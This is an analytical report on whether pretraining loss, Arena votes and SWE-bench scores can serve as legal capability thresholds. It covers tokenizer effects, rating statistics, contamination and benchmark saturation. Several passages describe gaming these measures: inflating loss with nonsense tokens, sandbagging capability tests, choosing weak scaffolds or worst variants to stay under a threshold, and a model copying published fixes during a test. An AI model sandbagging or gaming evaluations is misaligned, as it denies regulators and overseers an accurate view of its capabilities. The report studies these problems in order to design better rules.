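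This problem already affects the two leading companies. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that they were not proposing a specific rule and that adjusting for the difference would not be hard.

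A simple partial solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters in the text instead of the number of tokens. If the line of code has 20 characters, both models have a loss of 0.15 per character. A limit would then have to use loss per character from the start, because none of OpenAI's published figures do.

Tokenizers can also change within one company. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the larger set of tokens it introduced with GPT-4o. With a larger set, each token usually covers more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, the figures would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to later models.

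Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. Paloma, a benchmark from Magnusson and colleagues (2023), measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model that predicts one kind well may predict another poorly. OpenAI's figures are for its own code. A model trained mainly on biology papers could have a high loss on that code and still contain dangerous knowledge of viruses.

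Companies would need to use the same text to compare their models, but suitable text is hard to find. If the text is public, a model may have trained on it, which would make its loss misleadingly low. If the text is one company's private code, that company will not want to share it with rivals. An independent body could keep a secret collection of texts and run the measurement itself, but it would need access to every company's unfinished models.

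### Anthropic's figures and objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming OpenAI's openness and publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units.

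Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The table combines the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as oaoage reproduces them.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
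| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The measure is also easy to manipulate. Ifeng's *Anthropic Responds to the Idea of an AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Suppose a developer adjusts a model so that it always assigns 5% of its probability to nonsense tokens. The probability of every real token falls by 5%, and the loss rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model with a loss of 0.69 would then appear to be at 0.74, above a limit of 0.70, although it would still rank the real tokens in the same order.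 An auditor might catch this change, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. According to Ifeng, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods, and might then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

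Kaplan would instead track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan also discusses outside evaluators working inside the companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks.

Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover most of this, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki repeated in an interview published on 7 December that companies "must establish a stopping point". That statement does not explain how a limit would account for reinforcement learning.

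Davidmanheim partly defends the measure, arguing that most other plausible measures are easier to game than a pretrained model's perplexity. Capability tests are open to sandbagging, so Kaplan's objection applies to them too. But Davidmanheim agrees that limits on pretraining alone are not enough.

Governments could not simply turn a perplexity limit into a rule on publishing weights, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can continue reinforcement learning after release. If a developer published a model like GPT-4o under such a rule, another company could train it further into something closer to o3, and the regulator could not have predicted this from the perplexity it checked before release.

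## The Arena leaderboard: ranking models by users' votes

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking people which answers they prefer. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. Its users write the prompts and judge the answers, so it has no fixed questions or answer key, unlike the benchmarks behind the Epoch index. It is among the best-known AI rankings, so a company could reasonably take it to be one of the "mainstream public evaluations" in China's draft catalogue.

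### From votes to ratings

In what Arena calls a battle, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them. The user then votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also apply to chess and other sports. Each model i has a strength π, and the probability that it beats model j is

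P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena's software calculates the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, and B beats model C in 60% of theirs. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B and 2.25 times as strong as C, so A should beat C 69% of the time, even if users have never compared the two.

The published ratings put these strengths on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

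P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 26 | 53.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

With a 10-point gap, users would prefer the higher-rated model's answer 51.4% of the time. It would take about 4,600 direct battles between the two models, ignoring ties, to distinguish that win rate from an even split with 95% confidence. For a 2-point gap, it would take about 116,000.

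### Corrections for style and exposure

Voters may reward an answer's appearance as well as its content. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, therefore added four features to the rating model, which are an answer's length and how many headings, bold passages and list items it contains. Suppose two language models give equally good answers, but one gives longer answers and wins 55% of their battles. Without the added features, the rating model would put it 35 points ahead. With them, the rating model attributes the advantage to length and rates the two equally, provided that voters favour long answers to the same extent whichever model writes them.

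Adjusting the ratings removes only the biases somebody has thought to measure. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a correction for each bias. It had already gone back to unadjusted ratings for its search list, where style affected votes differently.

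New models also have fewer votes than old ones. A University of Michigan study found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and could otherwise overrate a new model (Michigan Engineering, 2025). Since July 2025, Arena has given extra weight to battles involving models that appear less often, which makes the ratings fairer but widens their margins of error.

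### When two models are tied

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval for each rating. It gives every model a unique rank by rating, along with the range of ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Two models are tied if their ranges of ranks overlap.

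Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how wide a model's range of possible ranks can be. ITHome, a Chinese technology site that republishes Arena's main lists every week, listed the new model 9th overall for 13–19 July 2026, with a rating of 1486 ± 11. The models in 8th and 10th place were also rated 1486. Only three models had intervals entirely above Kimi K3's, so it could have ranked as high as 4th, but it could also have ranked 19th or lower.

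Arena used to display only each model's best possible rank, which favoured new models because their intervals are wide. Under that method, the same votes would have ranked Kimi K3 4th.

A top-ten rule would have to specify which of these ranks it uses. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max Preview had a published rank of 18th that week, but its best possible rank was 6th. The rule would have covered both Chinese models if it used the best possible rank, only Kimi K3 if it used the published rank, and neither if it used the worst possible rank.

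### Four models within two points

By late November, competition for the last places in the top ten was even closer. The table uses ITHome's list for 16–22 November, with the best possible ranks calculated from the list's rounded intervals.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 3 |
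| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 3 |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 ± 4 | 44,364 | below 10 |

Even the tenth-placed model, which had more than 64,000 votes, could have ranked third. More votes would narrow the intervals, but a two-point difference would still not matter to anyone using the models.

The bank MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) describes the margins between first and tenth place as frequently shrinking to "statistically insignificant differences", but in the July and November lists discussed here, the intervals of the first and tenth models did not overlap. The votes were enough to separate those two models, but not to determine which models belonged just inside the cut-off.

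Anthropic held six of the ten places in late November, Google three and Meta one. Those were all separately released models, but earlier lists gave two places to the same model at different reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each took two places in the July list and in ITHome's list for 31 August to 6 September. If each model had taken only one place, Kimi K3 would have moved up from 9th to 7th in July, and from 12th to at least 10th in September.

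### Kimi K3's changing rank

Kimi K3 moved in and out of the top ten during its first two months and then fell well below it. The next table shows its rank on three of Arena's lists. The figures for the second week come from 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings*, and the rest come from ITHome, which did not publish a coding list in November.

| Week in 2026 | Overall rating | Overall rank | Coding rank | Front-end rank |
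|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 July | 1486 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 20–26 July | 1485 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| 31 August – 6 September | 1489 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 9–15 November | 1487 | 20 | – | 19 |
| 16–22 November | 1488 | 22 | – | 22 |

Kimi K3 was probably back in 10th place in the last week of August. ITHome's September article describes its rank as unchanged, but the accompanying table shows it falling two places to 12th. The table is more likely to be right, because two new models had entered above it. If so, a rule based on the overall list would have covered Kimi K3 in mid-July, stopped covering it a week later, covered it again in late August and stopped again in September.

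There is no sign that the model itself changed. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The number of votes rose from 3,024 in July to 18,090 in September and 44,364 in late November, as expected if Arena kept a single entry throughout. The label changed to "Kimi K3 (Max)". According to the changelog entry for the agent list, the new name reflects the model's reasoning setting.

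Kimi K3's overall rating also barely moved, staying between 1485 and 1489. The model fell ten places between early September and late November while losing only one point, because other companies had released models that voters liked slightly better. Unlike its earlier moves across the cut-off, its absence from the November top ten was statistically clear, because all ten models' intervals were entirely above its own. Voters would still be expected to prefer the tenth-placed model to Kimi K3 only about 52% of the time.

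The choice of list mattered as much as the date. When Moonshot published the weights, the latest lists ranked Kimi K3 11th overall, 8th in coding and 1st in front-end development (building the visible part of a website or app). In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone treated the front-end result as a hint that the gap with American companies was closing. China's draft would restrict Kimi K3 at any rank because of its parameter count, but whether it would restrict a smaller model with the same results would depend on the list.

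The same was true of Chinese models generally in late November. None was in the overall top 20, but Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was 9th in front-end development.

Arena also has lists for search, documents, images and agents, and it changes how it calculates them. On 18 November it dropped one of the measures in its agent ranking because leading models now rarely made the mistake it tracked, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. The measure had become saturated even though the ranking is based on what real users do.

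### Private tests and the best of many scores

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how this affected the ranking. The researchers combined several datasets totaling 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unannounced models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' replies about their own identity. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena.

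"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta in the period before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants and publish only the one with the best score.

Picking the highest-scoring variant inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner's score is usually too high by chance. If errors are normally distributed, the best of 27 equal variants scores on average about two standard errors too high. Kimi K3's interval of ± 11 after about 3,000 votes implies a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the expected gain is about 11 points for 27 variants and about 13 for 50.

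In its reply, Arena similarly estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected, fairly, that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. If variants do differ in quality, part of the winner's higher score is deserved.

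Even Arena's lower figure of 11 points is large compared with the gaps near a cut-off. It would have lifted the model ranked tenth in late November to fourth. Arena points out that the bias fades as users cast new votes after the release. That helps people who consult the ranking months later, but the new votes come too late for a rule on publishing weights.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was normal statistical noise. Arena was right, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

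A developer that wanted to stay out of a restricted top ten could use the same method in reverse and publish the variant that voters liked least. Customers might also like that variant less, which would limit the developer's willingness to do this.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers also learn from Arena's users, and some receive far more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The published paper gives 8.9% for models whose data and code are public as well as their weights, and adding the other open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

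Access to prompts is valuable because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer that trains on one month's prompts will therefore have seen some of the next month's test, so contamination is possible even when users write the questions.

Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by fine-tuning a small model on three mixtures of data. They compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and also tested the fine-tuned model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

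| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that an AI model judged these answers, so the result does not show how much the training would raise a rating based on human votes. The result is still good evidence that a model can get much better at answering Arena's prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

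The paper's other main concern was the removal of old models. It found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on older prompts, while its rivals face newer ones. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a similar shift in tasks, retiring one halfway through changed the final order.

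Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked a score as preliminary if the votes come from before the model's release. It has not adopted the paper's proposals to set a fixed limit on private variants and publish every score. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena argued that if this testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

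Private testing could help a regulator estimate a model's rank before anyone publishes the weights. Arena would need to send every result directly to the regulator, and the developer could not be allowed to withdraw a variant that scored too high.

### Llama 4: a rank for different weights

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because it did not seem better than models ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had submitted an experimental version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one users could download.

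Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena now requires developers that launch a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and it removes the model from the list if they differ.

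A top-ten rule would have restricted Maverick's weights because users' votes put a different set of weights in second place. The opposite error would be more dangerous, since a developer could submit a mediocre version, receive a low rank and then publish a stronger one.

A rule on weights would therefore have to identify the exact file that users tested. The developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if any part of the file does. After publication, anyone could check that the downloaded weights produced the same code.

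Matching files would not be quite enough, because a model's rating also depends on its setup. In April 2026, an earlier version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. A good system prompt could win votes without any change to the weights, and people who download the model can replace the prompt. The current policy no longer mentions letting developers choose a system prompt.

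### Preference and capability

The votes are good evidence of which answers Arena's users prefer, but weaker evidence of what a model can do. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch's index in November, yet on Arena's overall list it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had added in February. GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder on Epoch's index, was not in Arena's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th, seven places below the model it succeeded, although their intervals overlapped.

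One likely reason is that many everyday prompts are too easy to show differences between the best models. Another is that users cannot always tell whether an answer to a difficult question is correct. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof may prefer the clearer of two answers without noticing an error in it. At the time of Singh and colleagues' study, Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded many long tasks.

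The votes separate models better when users can see whether the result works. On the front-end list, where users can try the finished web page, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in late November, 81 points ahead of the tenth-placed model, which corresponds to a win rate of about 61%. On the overall list, the gap between first and tenth was only 26 points.

Rankings based on users' preferences do not directly measure the abilities that most concern governments. Few users ask for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and a model that refuses such a request may lose the vote even if it has knowledge that fine-tuning could bring out. A large lead on a relevant ranking could justify testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, but 11th place on the overall ranking would not justify skipping the tests.

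## SWE-bench Verified: what saturation and contamination do to a score

Arena's voters cannot always tell whether an answer is right, but a coding benchmark can check a model's code by running it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, became the standard test of this kind, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, after finding that many of its tests were faulty and that some of the answers had been in models' training data. A law that set a score threshold on this benchmark would have relied on the same faulty tests and leaked answers.

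### The tasks and the first check

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A model gets the description of a real fault and the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. The changed code must pass every hidden test. Some of these tests failed before the project's own programmers fixed the fault and passed afterwards, and the others check that the change has not broken anything else.

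The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many tasks that were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. This removed 68.3% of the checked tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the original. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because they came from public projects.

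### Why the best scores stopped rising

The best score rose almost 42 points in a year, reaching 74.9% by August 2025. Over the next six months it rose only 6 points, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults:

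- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required a detail that the description never mentioned. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra changes. One project had repaired three faults together, but the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

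The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because they were difficult for o3. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. Even that is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate (*SWE-bench Verified*). If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. The benchmark could therefore be saturated at a score well below 100%.

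Some models knew details that the task descriptions did not give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI does not attribute all 31 solutions to memory, but a model that remembers the original repair can pass a narrow test that a model with better programming ability fails without that memory.

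OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to elicit details they should not have been able to produce. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or exact wording for some tasks. This is good evidence of contamination, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so the experiment does not show how much contamination raised their scores.

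### The replacement and its repair

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the repair, and one would pass only an incorrect program.

Scores on the new benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers found 249 in a separate one. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and did not name another.

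In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Whenever engineers corrected a faulty task description, another engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone.

They also blocked internet access during the test, because one leading model had copied published repairs from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it passed only 237 of those. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark. Looking up an answer during a test, like remembering one from training, inflates the score.

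The repaired benchmark was already saturated at release, with Claude Opus 5 solving 99.4% of it. It can still distinguish between weaker models, and includes a "Hard" set of 51 tasks. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems that *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* says come from private code. Epoch AI still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

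### How researchers detect contamination

One way to check for contamination is to write new questions meant to be equally hard. If a model scores 90% on the old test and 80% on the new one, contamination might explain the 10-point gap, but the new questions could also be harder. Researchers can check this by giving both tests to people, or to older models that finished training before the old test was public. If these people or older models also score 10 points lower on the new test, it is harder, and the gap is not evidence of contamination.

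Another way to detect contamination is to ask a model for details it could know only from having seen the task. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked models to name the faulty file using only the description of the fault. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), the models were right up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for other projects. Since the 53% shows that models can often guess the file, only the difference suggests memory. Part of that difference could arise because SWE-bench file names are easier to guess.

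This method can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned from a task without being able to recite it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that models' repairs differed too much from the originals to have been copied word for word, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes asking for the same repair in several separate sessions, on the theory that a remembered answer will hardly vary. However, answers would also hardly vary on an easy task with only one sensible repair.

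Researchers can also compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cut-off, the date of its latest training data, but the newer tasks may be harder. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks written after the model's release. Because the two sets contain different tasks, contamination alone is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 30 points.

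Chen and colleagues therefore kept the tasks and disguised the projects. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions ("QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), rearranged the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
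| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

Gemini's score probably fell more than it would have on the full benchmark, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming files and functions lowered scores more than any other single change, by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

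The disguise removes familiarity with the project as well as any memory of the answers, so not all of the drop is contamination in the ordinary sense. A programmer who knows a popular project well also works faster when its files have their usual names, and this knowledge is useful to real customers.

Disguising the tasks could also make them harder in themselves. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini still solved 17.3% of them. This suggests that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but the evidence is weak because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. The model lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

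### What an inflated score does to an index

In an index that is a weighted average, the effect of an inflated result is the inflation multiplied by the benchmark's weight. If contamination adds 10 points to a benchmark with 10% of the weight, the index rises by one point:

10 × 0.10 = 1

At that weight, the drops that Chen and colleagues measured would equal 0.6 to 1.4 index points. A model that should have scored 49.5 could then cross a threshold of 50. A one-point change can also affect a threshold based on rank, since one point separated the top two models when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index.

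Contamination rarely affects only one benchmark, because a developer that collects training data from the internet may pick up many tests at once. Benchmarks with public questions make up 40% of the weight in version 5 of the index, so inflating all their scores by 10 points would add 4 points to the index. In December, that would have raised MiniMax-M4 from 47 points to 51, the score of the tenth-placed model.

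In an index with fewer tests, each test has more effect on the total. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index* describes the firm's separate Coding Agent Index as an equally weighted average of three benchmarks, so 10 extra points on one of them add 3.3 to the total. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8. If the three tests had equal weights at the time, GPT-5.5 must have scored about 33 points higher on the new test than on the old one.

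On a logistic scale such as Epoch's, contamination distorts capability estimates most when a test is already nearly saturated. If the estimate is based on that test alone, a rise from 88% to 98% increases it by almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

### How small errors change ranks

As a benchmark saturates, the gap between two models' scores shrinks faster than the random error in those scores. Suppose a new model's odds of solving a task are 1.5 times its predecessor's, and both models take a 500-task test.

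| Predecessor's score | New model's score | Gap in tasks | Typical chance error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50 | 16 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 3 | 4 |

The improvement is the same in both rows. On the harder test, the gap between the models is about three times the typical chance error, so the new model would almost certainly rank first. On the saturated test, the gap is smaller than the chance error, so the older model could easily rank first. Three faulty tasks could also cancel that gap.

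Saturation is common. BenchLM, a site that collects test results, counted 295 benchmarks with percentage scores in October 2026, and the best model scored at least 90% on 105 of them. Alter (2026), a columnist for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports the count in *Scoring High Is Not the Same as Delivering*.

The models' results are close together on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The next table gives the number of failed tasks, calculated from the published percentages, for eight of the 11 models that Dan and colleagues tested.

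| Model | Full benchmark | Tasks failed out of 642 | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 4 | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 6 | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 16 | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 20 | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 28 | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 29 | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 44 | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 82 | 52.9% |

One task separates GLM-5.3 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If a law restricted the top five models, one faulty test could determine which of the two developers needed a licence. Using only the Hard set would spread the scores out but also change the order. Claude Sonnet 5 is eighth of the 11 models on the full benchmark and joint fourth on the Hard set. The Hard set ranking is also uncertain, because each task is worth 2 points.

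A fixed score threshold fails differently, by covering almost every new model. The best score on the original SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 7 points a month, so a threshold set 20 points above it would have been reached in about three months. In July, when the best score was 80.3%, a threshold of 80% would have covered only the leaders. On the repaired version, all 11 models exceed 80%, even the small Haiku 5.5. Part of the rise in scores comes from removing faulty tasks, so a regulator that repaired its benchmark but kept the same threshold would restrict more models by accident.

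Raising the threshold to 99% would not help for long. It would cover only Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.1 would fall below the threshold if it failed one more task. Scores above 99% would also leave too little room to distinguish a slightly better model from a much more dangerous one.

### Reasons to score high and reasons to score low

A high score helps to sell a model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. A Chinese doctoral student quoted in Lei's *Can Large-Model Leaderboards Be Trusted?* (2026) says developers can train for a test by using the real questions, sometimes with the numbers changed, or by working out what the questions cover and generating similar practice material. A search for copied text would miss the second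 method. That method also teaches the model something, though perhaps only enough to pass that kind of test.

Under a rule that restricts high scorers, a developer could withhold its results or publish only those from its own private benchmark. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 included a score on an internal coding test, and Ganhotra points out that nobody outside the company can check that score.

Developers can also affect a score through ordinary choices about how to run the test. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffolding. Developers have also left out tasks that would not run on their computers, and GPT-5's published result used only 477 of the 500 tasks. Today a company has good reason to choose the set-up that scores highest. Under an export rule, it might prefer a simple set-up that scores lower, and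 it could describe that set-up truthfully.

Developers could also use evidence of contamination to argue that a model falls below a legal threshold. Anthropic already screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation, according to *SWE Atlas*. Suppose a law restricts models that score 75% or more, and a developer reports 82% but argues that contamination added 10 points, making the corrected score 72%. The regulator would need to decide in advance who has to prove the inflation and which method of estimating it to accept, because the methods produce different results.

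Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with than a weak set-up. A low score alone does not show whether a model could not do the tasks or could have done them but did not. A regulator can run the test itself, use several set-ups and compare the results with the model's performance on related work. An unexpectedly low score would justify closer examination but would not prove cheating.

### Private, refreshed and independent tests

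Even private questions can leak. If a tester sends them to a model through its developer's online service, the developer may be able to read them in its logs. Under a rule on weights, the regulator can avoid this by asking for the weights and running the model on its own computers, so that the questions never reach the developer.

However, private questions make faults harder to find. Outsiders found errors in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. Private tests also tend to be small, since experts have to write them. If a model solves half of DeepSWE's 113 problems, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Alter gives a more extreme case, a programming test from Surge AI with only 60 tasks, each worth 1.7 points. Surge AI also sells training data to AI companies, so it would have a conflict of interest if a law relied on its tests.

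Refreshed questions deal with contamination more directly, since a model cannot have trained on a question written after its training ended. They are especially suitable for a test just before release. But each new set may differ in difficulty, as GPT-5.4 mini's scores of 46.8% and 17.3% suggest. A regulator would have to test several older models on both the old and new questions and use the results to convert the threshold, much as Epoch links different tests on its index.

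An independent tester can apply the same conditions to every model. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, used one simple scaffold for all models instead of letting each developer use its own. This makes the comparison fairer but can understate what some models can do. When Dan and colleagues tried three scaffolds, GLM-5.3's score varied by only 0.9 points, but Inkling's varied by 7.5. A regulator who wants to measure a model's highest capability should try several scaffolds and use the best result.

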